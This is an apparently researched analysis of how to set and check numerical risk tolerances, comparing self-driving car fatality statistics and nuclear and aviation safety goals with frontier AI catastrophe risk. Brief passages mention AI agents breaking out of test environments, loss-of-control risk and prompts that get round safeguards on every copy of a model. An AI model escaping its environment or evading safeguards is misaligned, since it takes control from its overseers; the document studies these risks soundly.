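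The value of k depends heavily on which country's roads and what speed the analyst picks. Koopman and Widen give a British rate of one death per 192 million miles, which at 30 mph is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, so k rises to 0.64. A per-hour criterion also allows slower vehicles more deaths per mile. At 30 mph, 10⁻⁷ per hour allows one death per 300 million miles, but for a shuttle that averages 10 mph it allows one per 100 million miles, which is not much better than the American average.

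Technical guidance from the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) says that the number is based on aggregate accident data for EU roads and takes no account of how competent and careful drivers perform, although the regulation directs manufacturers to consider those drivers where data exist. The EU therefore has a number for ordinary traffic but none for the competent and careful driver, and it does not specify how the two standards relate. The JRC also suggests tightening the criteria over time, because the public is less forgiving of crashes by automated vehicles.

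The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, objected to the draft regulation for a different reason. It thought regulators should set the acceptable level of safety and manufacturers should only have to show that they meet it. Under the regulation, the manufacturer proposes the level and the approval authority reviews it, so the manufacturer has a large say in both the acceptable level of safety and the estimate of how safe its product is.

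### How much a clean record proves

The simplest evidence that a target has been met is a long distance driven with no deaths. Such a record rules out death rates above a limit that is easy to derive, though it can never show that the rate is zero.

Suppose deaths occur independently and at a constant rate λ per mile. Over T miles, the expected number is λT, and the probability of seeing none is

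P(no deaths) = e^(−λT)

If λ is high, a clean record is unlikely. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

e^(−λT) = 0.05

λ = −ln(0.05) / T = 2.996 / T ≈ 3 / T

The rule of three gives the zero-event bound, the highest rate still compatible, at a stated confidence, with having seen no events. After 100 million miles without a death, for example, the bound at 95% confidence is 3 deaths per 100 million miles. The true rate may be far lower, but a fleet with any higher rate would have had a more than 95% chance of at least one death over that distance.

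RAND's *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, took 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as the human baseline for judging automated cars. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance a fleet must drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 mph would need more than 12 years to drive that far.

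The test is also unfair to good vehicles, because a fleet with a death rate 80% below the human one would still have a 45% chance of at least one death in 275 million miles. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and a second raises it to about 580 million.

Proving an improvement takes much longer. Suppose the fleet's true rate is 20% below the human rate, or 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles. The evaluator now has to distinguish 0.872 from 1.09 when both counts vary by chance. The distance needed, in units of 100 million miles, is roughly

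M = z² × 0.872 / (1.09 − 0.872)²

Here z is the number of standard deviations the evaluator wants between the two rates. For 95% confidence, z is 1.645 and M is about 5 billion miles. But a fleet that really was 20% better would then pass only about half the time, because chance would push its death count too high in the other half. Giving it an 80% chance of passing raises z to about 2.49 and the distance to 11 billion miles, which is RAND's figure. By then the fleet would have killed about 99 people, compared with the 124 that human drivers would have killed over the same distance.

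In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes the study's conclusion that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety". He adds that people treat a death caused by a computer differently from one caused by a human driver, though he expects this to change with experience. If he is right about current attitudes, the public may want an improvement larger than 20%, which would be easier to detect.

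### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, about 4 million short of RAND's first distance. With no fatal crashes over those miles, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its fatal crash rate at 1.10 per 100 million miles, which happens to match the US death rate for 2025.

However, Waymo publishes only a combined rate for deaths and serious injuries, and the rounded figure of 0.01 per million miles implies between two and four such crashes in all. Any number of those, from none to all of them, could have been fatal. The fatality rate for each possibility, with an exact 95% confidence interval, is:

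| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Rate per 100 million miles | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 1.36 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.01 to 2.05 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.09 to 2.66 |
| 3 | 1.11 | 0.23 to 3.23 |
| 4 | 1.47 | 0.40 to 3.78 |

The upper limit in the first row is 1.36 rather than 1.10 because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

This table should compare Waymo with the human rate of vehicles in fatal crashes per mile, not deaths per mile. The IIHS estimate of about one fatal crash in 50 million miles implies roughly 2 per 100 million in the cities where Waymo drives. Waymo would be clearly better than that if it had no fatal crashes, but with even one, the interval around its rate just reaches the human rate. Waymo also counts crashes regardless of fault, so a crash in which a speeding driver hit a stationary robotaxi and died would count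 against it.

The evidence on serious injuries is much clearer. At the human rate of 0.21 serious or fatal crashes per million miles, Waymo's cars would have had about 57. Even if they had four such crashes, the upper end of the confidence interval for their rate is more than 80% below the human rate. It would be surprising if a fleet with so few serious crashes killed people as often as human drivers do. Koopman and Widen are less sure that data on milder crashes can predict deaths, mainly because a software failure shared across the fleet could cause a cluster of severe crashes with no warning in the earlier data.

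The calculation also assumes that the same unchanging driver drove all 271 million miles. Waymo has updated its software during that time, so the bound strictly applies only if the updates didn't change the death rate. Judged only on its own record, a new version with 20 million miles and no deaths could have a rate as high as 15 deaths per 100 million miles. Engineers have good reasons to think that a new version resembles the old one, but those reasons come from knowledge of the software, not from the mileage.

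Waymo's growth has made RAND's distances look less unrealistic than they did in 2016. Waymo reported just over 220 million miles to the end of March 2026, roughly 50 million more than three months earlier. At that pace it would reach 11 billion miles in a little over 50 years, and a growing fleet would get there sooner. But Waymo drove these miles after regulators had let it carry passengers, so the miles could not have informed that decision. Although human driving has one of the best-measured baselines of any dangerous activity, counting deaths still cannot show before launch that a vehicle meets it.

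### What regulators accept before launch

Regulators in Europe and at the UN instead ask for a safety case, proof that the vehicle behaves properly in specified situations, and a plan for monitoring it in service. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is free from unreasonable risk. The manufacturer lists the hazards, explains how it has dealt with each one, and reports the results of simulations, track tests and road tests. The manufacturer must also, under the UN rules, run an audited safety management system, a set of company procedures that covers the vehicle from design to retirement.

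Behavioural requirements can be very exact. Under the EU regulation, an automated vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h in town must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. For another vehicle that cuts in front, the regulation sets the shortest time to collision at which the automated car must still avoid a crash. The table in the regulation fits the formula

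TTC = v / (2β) + ρ + τ / 2

where v is the speed at which the car is closing on the other vehicle, β its braking deceleration, ρ its reaction time and τ the time the brakes take to reach full force. For an ordinary car the regulation assumes braking at 6 m/s², a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a brake build-up of 0.3 seconds. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, the car must therefore avoid the collision if more than 1.64 seconds remain and the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in.

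No human driver could do this reliably. The same regulation assumes a reaction time of 1.5 seconds for approaching traffic at junctions, and with that delay the car would need about three seconds. The EU demands more than careful human driving in this situation, and an inspector can check the result on a test track in an afternoon. However, the requirement doesn't include a crash rate, and passing the test doesn't show how often the vehicle will meet situations outside it.

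The JRC guidance offers several ways to calculate the remaining risk. A manufacturer can simulate many traffic situations and weight each by how often it occurs on real roads, or replay records of past journeys with the new software in control. It can also treat a rare failure as a combination of more common ones. Suppose a car hits an obstacle only if its cameras and its radar both miss it, and each misses one obstacle in 1,000. If the two fail independently, both will miss the same obstacle about one time in a million. By the rule of three, it takes about 3,000 encounters without a miss to support each separate rate, but about 3 million to support the combined rate directly.

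The saving holds only if the cameras and radar fail independently. If heavy spray blinds both together, the true failure rate could be far closer to one in 1,000, and 3,000 failure-free encounters in dry weather would not reveal it. The JRC accepts the method only where the system's design supports some independence, and recommends combining the numbers with qualitative arguments.

An EU approval authority then decides whether to grant approval based on the documents, audits and tests. If it does, the regulation treats the remaining risk as "deemed to be acceptable" for entry into service, and the manufacturer stays responsible for safety over the vehicle's life. The United States has no such approval step for ordinary vehicles, because manufacturers certify their own. It relies more on oversight after vehicles are on the road, and NHTSA has asked for approval to keep collecting crash reports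 for automated vehicles for another three years.

The human baseline becomes useful again after launch. British ministers will have to report each year on whether the vehicles are as safe as careful drivers and whether the roads have become safer. The UN rules require manufacturers to investigate and report safety problems in service. How soon monitors detect a problem depends on which crashes they count. At Waymo's recent pace of about 50 million miles a quarter, a fleet that had deteriorated to the human level would have around ten crashes with serious injuries or deaths in three months, compared with fewer than one at Waymo's present rate. Only about one of those crashes would be fatal, so a regulator who counted only fatal crashes could need a year or more to be sure that the fleet had deteriorated.

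## What is missing for frontier AI catastrophe

Frontier AI has no reference rate comparable to the human driver's crash rate. Nobody has recorded a catastrophe caused by a frontier model, and analysts have not agreed on a unit of exposure equivalent to the mile driven. Frontier models also do not replace an existing system whose catastrophe rate could serve as a baseline. Even a long record without a catastrophe would be hard to interpret, because the models change with every release and all copies of a model share its flaws.

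### Four years without a catastrophe

The public began to use these models widely after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Four years have passed without a known catastrophe, so the rule of three gives a zero-event bound, at 95% confidence, of

3 / (4 years) = 0.75 catastrophes per year

At that rate, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a given year would be 1 − e^(−0.75), or 53%. The true rate is presumably much lower, but four years without a catastrophe are too few to establish that.

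Suppose a government would tolerate one catastrophe in 10,000 years, or 10⁻⁴ a year. Assuming a constant rate, supporting that figure from the record alone would take 3 / 10⁻⁴ = 30,000 years without a catastrophe, about six times as long as people have kept written records. Even a limit of 1% a year, which many people would find alarmingly high, would take 300 years without one.

A robotaxi company can collect miles faster by running more cars, and AI companies handle enormous numbers of queries, so it is tempting to count those instead of years. Suppose people send a trillion queries a year. Four years without a catastrophe then bound the rate at 3 / (4 × 10¹²), or 7.5 × 10⁻¹³ per query, which sounds very safe. But the annual risk is the risk per query times the number of queries in a year:

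7.5 × 10⁻¹³ × 10¹² = 0.75 catastrophes per year

The trillion cancels out, as any other volume would. Counting users or hours of use gives the same answer.

Growth makes the bound looser. If queries doubled every year, the latest year would account for 8/15 of the four-year total. If risk rises in line with queries, the bound for a year at the latest volume is 3 × 8/15, or 1.6 catastrophes.

The same algebra applies to cars, but a driving target allows more deaths as the fleet drives more miles, because each robotaxi mile can replace a mile driven by a human, which also carries risk. A fleet with three deaths in 275 million miles roughly matches human drivers, but few people would accept three AI catastrophes, however many questions the models had answered.

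### What to count instead of miles

The unit of exposure matters because the estimated risk rises with whatever is counted. An analyst might count queries if the danger comes from a single answer, or users if it comes from a few determined attackers who each send thousands of queries. For models that act on their own, the unit might be agent-hours, the time they spend working. Model-years, the time each model stays in service, would suit a danger such as theft of the model.

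A company can make the same model look safer by choosing a convenient unit. Giving dangerous help once in ten million conversations sounds rarer than giving it a hundred times a week, but the two rates are the same for a model that has a billion conversations a week. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, warn of "risk hacking" if companies can choose their own method of measuring risk. The act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, but Gasiola and colleagues found no specific method for calculating it in the act's impact assessment or the European Commission's later guidelines.

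Even time may be the wrong unit for a rate of loss of control. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) splits this risk into a part that grows with each month spent at a given level of capability and a part that depends on how far capability advances, regardless of how quickly. A year's pause would add only to the first part. The split is useful for thinking about pauses, but nobody has measured either part, and the paper's figures are assumptions.

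### Uneven histories without AI

The nearest thing to an incumbent is the history of similar harms without AI, and how much of it exists depends on the domain.

Cyberattacks have the longest record. The telecoms company Verizon publishes yearly counts of data breaches, which *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) uses as evidence. The two latest editions cover 12,195 and more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. Almost all were far too small to count as catastrophes, but the NotPetya malware of 2017 did about $10 billion of damage by a White House estimate, ten times the threshold in California's SB 53. Far fewer biological attacks are on record. The anthrax letters of 2001, probably the best-known case in the United States, killed five people. An analyst could derive a rate from such cases, but adding or removing one event would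 change it a lot.

Loss of control has no such history. Ziosi and colleagues list the lack of relevant historical data as an obstacle to measuring this risk in particular. AI agents have broken out of test environments, but without causing mass harm, and there is no earlier population of machines whose escapes researchers could count.

Cyberattacks are the one domain with a long record of incidents without AI, and that record has also more or less stopped growing. Mengesha and colleagues assume that nearly every sophisticated cyberattack on the financial sector now involves AI in some way. If they are right, new breaches add little to the record of what attackers could do without it.

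### New releases and shared flaws

A new model can behave very differently from the one it replaces. Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's figures to estimate how often ChatGPT's default model responded badly in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The rate was about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October to December. An average over the two years from January 2024 would overstate the rate for the model people were using at the end.

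In that case the change was an improvement. For catastrophe, the worry is that a change will increase the risk, because developers release new models to do more, and some of the new abilities may be dangerous. An analyst who sets aside older models' records has very little data left. For example, a model with six months of service and no catastrophes has a zero-event bound of six catastrophes a year.

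*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) illustrates how little evidence a clean record with weak models might provide about the danger of stronger ones. It assumes, in its baseline, a 75% chance of catastrophe over a period of very rapid AI progress, with three quarters of the hazard in the second half of the capability scale. A 75% chance corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386, since 1 − e^(−1.386) = 0.75. A quarter of that, 0.347, falls in the first half, so the chance of getting halfway without a catastrophe is e^(−0.347), or 71%. If that happens, the chance of a catastrophe in the second half is about 65%. The inputs are assumptions, and a reader may find 75% far too high. But under any similar hazard curve, one should expect a clean record with weak models whether or not strong ones are dangerous.

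The rule of three also assumes that failures are independent, and copies of one model are not. A prompt that gets round the safeguards of one copy will probably work on the others until the developer fixes it. Statisticians have a rough correction for this. If the failures of n copies have a correlation of ρ, the copies provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.01, a million copies are worth about 100. Robotaxis that share software have this problem too, but their roads and traffic vary from day to day in ways that test the software afresh. A model could answer billions of ordinary questions without ever meeting the conditions that would expose a dangerous flaw.

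Developers can create some of those conditions in tests, but the results don't measure how often harm occurs in the world. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) covers 210 benchmarks, or standard sets of tests, and recommends calling their results observed frequencies rather than probabilities. Benchmarks typically come without confidence intervals, and only 36 of the 210 distinguish between more and less severe harms. To convert a 2% failure rate on a benchmark's prompts into a yearly risk, an analyst would need to know how often real users send similar prompts and what they do with the answers.

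### Counts without exposure

Several organisations do collect reports of harm from AI, mostly from the news. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) quotes the Stanford AI Index, which recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, and treats the rise as a sign that companies are deploying AI faster than anyone can assure its safety. The counts can't support that conclusion by themselves. As Mengesha and colleagues point out, a raw count mixes at least three things:

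reported incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harms reported

Incidents in the index rose by 55% from 2024 to 2025. Assuming the share of incidents reported stayed the same, incidents per use fell by about half if AI use tripled, and rose by 55% if it stayed flat.

Tripling is plausible. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that conversations in which Americans sought support from chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Conversations in which the chatbot responded badly rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, so total harm grew even though the share of bad responses fell from 60% to about 33%. These estimates are shaky because they assume that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT. After allowing for errors in the inputs, Mengesha and colleagues gave only 59% weight to the conclusion that use had grown and harm per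 conversation had fallen. Still, the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports, contained just two matching incidents for 2024.

The same method works better for driverless cars, which have crash reports and at least rough mileage. Reported incidents nearly doubled from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. The method fails for AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms because nobody knows how many attempts there were. Attackers do not disclose their attempts, and firms seldom report the ones that fail. Even the trend in successful attacks is unclear. Recorded breaches at large firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Mengesha and colleagues think the fall is mostly due to noise and changes in who gives Verizon data, and they decline to say whether the danger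 is growing.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a news-based count misses by comparing the AI Incident Database with California's official collision record. California requires companies that test automated cars to report collisions within ten days and mileage every year. From 2019 to early 2025, the database had at most four automated-car incidents a month, while the official record had up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was only 0.12. The researchers then used each source to sort the months into six phases, such as "rare occurrence" and "rapid expansion". The sources agreed in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance. The database had no incidents in more than half the months, although California had at least one collision in every month.

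Exposure is easier to measure for cars than for deepfakes. Nobody records deepfake use, so Abraham and colleagues had to estimate exposure from the number of programmers who had starred eight popular tools on the code-sharing site GitHub. They accept that such results describe patterns of reporting more than risk.

Better reporting would help count common harms. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) notes that medicine took more than a century to develop the shared vocabulary, diagnostic tests and reporting systems needed to count drug side effects. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report some serious incidents, but according to Mengesha and colleagues, neither law requires the reports to be public. Even a perfect incident register would contain no catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. It could record near misses, but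 nobody yet knows how many near misses to expect for each catastrophe.

### Disasters that leave no one to count them

Human extinction could never appear in humanity's own records. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this biases estimates of the risk. They have in mind mainly natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and enormous volcanic eruptions. Let P be the chance of a disaster in some past period and Q the chance that humanity survives it. Given that people are alive to look back, the probability that the disaster happened is

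PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If the chance of a disaster (P) is 0.5 and the chance of surviving it (Q) is 0.1, survivors would infer from their past that the chance of the disaster was 0.05 / 0.55, or about 0.09. The real chance was 5.5 times as high, and this factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the past gives no grounds for confidence about disasters that would certainly kill everyone.

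The philosopher Teruji Thomas accepts the arithmetic and rejects the conclusion. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) argues that long survival is itself evidence that disasters are rare, and that this cancels the bias. Suppose people look back over n periods and find k eruptions, none of them fatal. If p is the chance of an eruption in each period, the probability of any particular history of this kind is

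pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × Qᵏ

The last factor does not contain p, so it does not affect the estimate of p. The best estimate is k/n, as it would be for a coin that landed heads k times in n tosses. Thomas adds that an observer on Mars, who would have been there whatever happened on Earth, would draw the same conclusion from Earth's record. He sees no reason for people on Earth to draw a different one from the same facts.

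A defender of the anthropic shadow might compare humanity to someone who fishes with a wide-meshed net and so learns nothing about small fish. Thomas replies that the size of the mesh normally doesn't depend on which fish are in the pond, whereas humanity's survival depends heavily on how dangerous the planet is. His reply seems stronger than the analogy, though he admits that part of it rests on a disputed view of how people should reason about their own existence.

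The dispute makes little practical difference for frontier AI so far. Even if Thomas is right and four years without extinction count in full, the upper bound on the rate is still 0.75 a year. If he is wrong, those years are even weaker evidence of a low rate. Smaller catastrophes, such as an attack that kills a few hundred people, would leave many witnesses, so the shadow does not affect them.

### The argument that a tolerance is impossible

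These gaps are the usual reason for not putting a number on acceptable risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief published that February, contrasts AI with aviation, where regulators have empirical data and understand how aircraft fail. For frontier AI, it cites the lack of historical data, the possibility of unprecedented failures and the difficulty of modelling how the technology interacts with society. The Forum calls numerical limits "significantly more challenging" for AI, which is weaker than calling them impossible. The stronger claim needs an argument like this:

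1. A quantified tolerance is a limit on the probability of a given harm over a given exposure.
2. Nobody can sensibly choose such a limit without a reliable estimate of that probability.
3. A reliable estimate requires a record of similar events or a well-tested model of how they happen.
4. Frontier AI catastrophe has neither.
5. Therefore nobody can sensibly choose a quantified tolerance for frontier AI catastrophe.

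Carpenter and colleagues give the fourth premise its best support. Regulators assessing a new drug know that it may damage the liver and what that damage looks like, so they only have to find out how often it happens. Analysts of frontier AI cannot even list the things that might go wrong. They can assign probabilities only to events they can describe, and some of the relevant events may be ones nobody has imagined.

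This is a serious problem for estimates, but a limit can specify an outcome without listing the ways it could happen. "More than 50 deaths in a single incident" covers even scenarios that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and colleagues think analysts should still try to estimate the risk. They point to the US terrorism insurance programme, which in 2024 asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spread radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. The precedent is only partly reassuring, because the insurers had to estimate the damage but not the likelihood of an attack. Carpenter and colleagues want underwriters to estimate both for AI, which amounts to building a risk model.

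The second premise is the weakest because it treats choosing a limit and checking it as one task. How much risk of mass death a society should accept in exchange for faster medical research depends on values and alternatives, so another decade of data on AI would inform the answer but not settle it. The Forum itself mentions "difficult discussions around normative tradeoffs" as a difficulty in addition to the missing data. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates a company that already gives its risks explicit scores but has never stated which score would be too high. That company could set a tolerance, at least on its own scale, without collecting more data.

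A limit can be useful before anyone can check it precisely. Someone defending the argument could weaken the second premise to say that a limit nobody can check is useless. This has some force, since a company could announce a limit of 10⁻⁴ a year and simply declare that it had met it. But the limit still shows how much evidence is missing. A zero-event bound of 0.75 is 7,500 times a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, so the developer has to make up the difference with evidence other than the clean record. Rough estimates may also be good enough. If informed estimates of the annual risk run from 1% to 10%, the model exceeds the limit even though the estimates differ tenfold. If they run from one in a million to 1%, the limit falls inside the range, and the regulator has to decide who bears the burden of proof.

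Without data, nobody can reliably estimate the rate of AI catastrophe. People can still choose a limit for it, but the choice is harder to justify. A limit for self-driving cars can be set as a multiple of the human crash rate. AI catastrophe has no comparable baseline, so anyone who proposes a limit of 10⁻⁴ a year needs some other reason to prefer it to 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁶.

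## Setting a tolerable level by reference to other risks

Regulators can justify a limit on risk by comparing it with a danger that people already live with. Nuclear and aviation regulators did this when deciding how rare a disaster should be. US nuclear regulators had hardly any serious reactor accidents to learn from, so they looked at other causes of death. Aviation regulators began with the accident record of aircraft already in service.

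### How the nuclear regulator chose its goals

In 1954 Congress required nuclear plants to provide "adequate protection" to the public and left the regulator to work out what that meant. For about two decades the regulator relied on cautious engineering assumptions and never stated how much risk remained. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) report *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), by Hossein Nourbakhsh, describes how the agency eventually set numerical safety goals.

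In 1973 staff at the NRC's predecessor suggested that a serious accident should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. They counted an accident as serious if it gave someone a radiation dose above the limits used in choosing reactor sites, which are too low to make most people ill right away. In 1976 the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards proposed the same frequency for an accident as harmful as the crash of a mid-sized jet airliner. The second proposal was much looser because it allowed a far worse accident to happen just as often.

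Neither proposal could be checked against experience. By the rule of three, confirming a limit of 10⁻⁶ would take 3 million reactor-years without a serious accident, or 30,000 years for a fleet of a hundred reactors. The 1973 figure was proposed two years before the Reactor Safety Study provided a method for calculating such frequencies. Nuclear regulators were therefore debating a risk tolerance before they had a usable risk estimate, which counts against the argument that the estimate has to come first.

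The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 made the question urgent, and the following year the advisory committee published a trial set of goals. It set the goals for cancer deaths by comparison with coal. It estimated that pollution from a coal plant kills between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, slightly more electricity than a 1,000-megawatt plant can generate in a year. A nuclear plant could cause no more than 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same output, and should aim for fewer than two. The upper limit matched the lowest estimate for coal. For deaths soon after an accident, the committee made the limits five times stricter.

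The committee also gave large accidents extra weight by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, so an accident that killed 1,000 people would count as much as about 4,000 separate deaths.

Others proposed very different levels, though they were all looking at roughly the same existing risks. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade body, suggested a limit of 10⁻⁵ a year on the risk of death for the person most exposed to a plant. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute suggested an upper bound of 10⁻⁴, because he thought people normally accept about that much risk in everyday life. Two engineers at General Atomic, a reactor company, offered two limits for accidents with a frequency of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year: 100 eventual cancer deaths under a "balanced" policy, or 0.1, a thousand times lower, under a stricter one.

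After two workshops, a round of public comment and a two-year trial, the NRC adopted its final goals in August 1986. People near a plant should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health". To make that measurable, the NRC took the average person living within a mile of the plant and limited their risk of prompt death from a reactor accident to 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. It set a similar limit of 0.1% for cancer deaths within ten miles. An American's chance of dying in an accident was about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the first limit works out as

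0.001 × (5 × 10⁻⁴) = 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year

or one in two million. In the inequality for relative targets, R_ref is the rate of death from car crashes, falls, fires and so on, and k is 0.001. Reactor accidents do not appear in it at all.

R_ref came from data, but the NRC had to choose k. It judged 0.1% low enough that people living or working near a plant would have no special concern. It also accepted that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant, so the figure marks a comfortably low level rather than the point where risk becomes intolerable. The NRC uses the goals mainly to judge whether its regulations are adequate, and a plant cannot get a licence just by meeting them.

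### Where one in a billion comes from

The aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour was derived from the accident rate of existing aircraft, although the limit itself doesn't mention that rate. An appendix to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, traces the figure to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight-hours and estimated that roughly 10% of these were caused by faults in the aircraft's systems. They reasoned that a new design should do no worse, which gave a limit of 10⁻⁷ severe accidents per flight-hour from all such faults together.

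An engineer working on the brakes or the autopilot cannot use that total, because nobody knows whether an aircraft meets it until every system has a calculated failure rate. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred possible system failures that would be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour

The Joint Aviation Authorities, a former group of European regulators, acknowledged in *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, their guidance on the same rule, that they had assumed the figure of about 100 failure conditions "arbitrarily". Their successor, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, kept this explanation. If an aircraft had 1,000 such failure conditions, each exactly at its limit, system faults alone would cause one severe accident per million hours, the same rate as all causes combined before Concorde.

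The accident record set the starting level, and an arbitrary division turned it into 10⁻⁹. The FAA has kept that value because aircraft designed under it have had an acceptable service record. But it warns against treating the number as an accident-rate goal or relying on it alone. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however low its calculated probability, and a calculated 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience shows that the failure can occur. Applying the number to AI does not bring with it the design practice that has made it work in aviation.

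The International Federation of Airworthiness has since offered a second justification for the starting figure of one fatal accident per million hours, noting that a person who lives to 100 has lived for about 876,000 hours. The comparison is weak because most deaths come in old age, so a 30-year-old passenger's risk of dying in an average hour is much lower than one in a million.

Dividing a total risk limit among causes is useful for any technology that can fail in several ways. Koessler and colleagues describe how US regulators once set a limit of 30 × 10⁻⁶ for each of three dangers from a rocket launch: explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. The regulators later replaced these with a single limit of 10⁻⁴, about the same total. A regulator could divide a limit on AI catastrophe between biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control in the same way, but would first need the total,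 which in aviation came from counting accidents.

### The nuclear rule applied to AI

The nuclear method needs no accident record, so it is easier to transfer. The following calculation is only an illustration, and the NRC has never proposed it. Suppose that a person's risk of death from AI catastrophe may be no higher than the risk the NRC allows for a reactor's neighbour, 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year. If a catastrophe has a yearly probability p and kills a fraction f of the world's population, and everyone is equally exposed, then

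p × f ≤ 5 × 10⁻⁷

An event that kills a tenth of humanity may have a probability of at most 5 × 10⁻⁶ a year, and extinction at most 5 × 10⁻⁷. With a world population of 8 billion, the rule allows an average of 4,000 deaths a year however they are bunched together:

| Deaths in one event | Highest frequency allowed |
|---|---|
| 50 | 80 times a year |
| 1,000 | 4 times a year |
| 1 million | once in 250 years |
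| 800 million | once in 200,000 years |
| 8 billion | once in 2 million years |

The bottom rows look strict, but the top rows are absurd because no government would tolerate 80 AI-assisted attacks a year that each killed 50 people. The rule fails there because it limits the risk to each individual, and 50 deaths among 8 billion people hardly change anyone's risk. The NRC's advisers noticed in 1985 that even the cancer goal was really an individual limit, because it does not depend on how many people an accident affects. That matters less for a power plant because the number of people nearby is limited.

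Many regulators therefore add a societal limit, which restricts how often a single event may kill a given number of people. Koessler and colleagues report a survey of these limits across industries and countries. For events with 1,000 deaths, the acceptable frequency ranged from 10⁻⁶ a year, in a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, to 10⁻¹¹ a year, in a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels. By contrast, many regulators use the same individual limit, 10⁻⁶ a year, probably because they copied it from one another. Limits borrowed from other industries are therefore fairly consistent for the risk to one person, but differ by up to a factor of 100,000 for mass deaths, which are the main worry with AI.

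The individual limit also depends on which regulator it comes from. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 10⁻⁴ and broadly acceptable below 10⁻⁶. Between the two, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If applied to extinction, the upper limit would permit a risk of almost 1% per century, 200 times what the American rule permits.

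The nuclear limit is hard to apply to AI partly because it covers each plant separately. Few people live within a mile of more than one plant, but any AI model could affect everyone. If 20 developers each kept the chance of extinction at 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year, the total would be about 10⁻⁵, so a regulator would have to set one limit for all models together and then divide it among them. The nuclear goals also exclude sabotage and the theft of nuclear material. In 1983 the NRC said it had no basis for measuring those risks and promised to do whatever was necessary to keep them very low. Many of the feared AI catastrophes are deliberate attacks, so using the nuclear number for them would apply it to the kind of risk for which the NRC declined to set a number.

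### Numbers proposed for AI

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) give the example of a tolerance of at most a 10% chance per year that a large language model helps someone damage critical infrastructure. The example combines a numerical probability with a harm described in words, which they suggest as a short-term solution while severity is hard to quantify. In the long run, they want both probability and severity to be numerical.

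A 10% annual risk is very high by the standards of the other industries. Over ten years, it gives a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of at least one such event. The harm could be fairly mild, though, since "damage" would cover anything from a brief local power cut to a national blackout. It is also unclear whether the limit applies to each model or to all of them combined. If ten models each carried an independent 10% risk, the chance of at least one event would be 65% every year. A regulator would have to settle both points before using this example as a tolerance.

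Campos and colleagues also sensibly propose that a developer whose risk tolerance departs significantly from those of other industries should document its reasons, for instance with a detailed cost-benefit analysis. Those industries' tolerances then serve as a default, and a company that wants a limit of 10⁻³ where comparable industries use 10⁻⁶ has to explain the difference.

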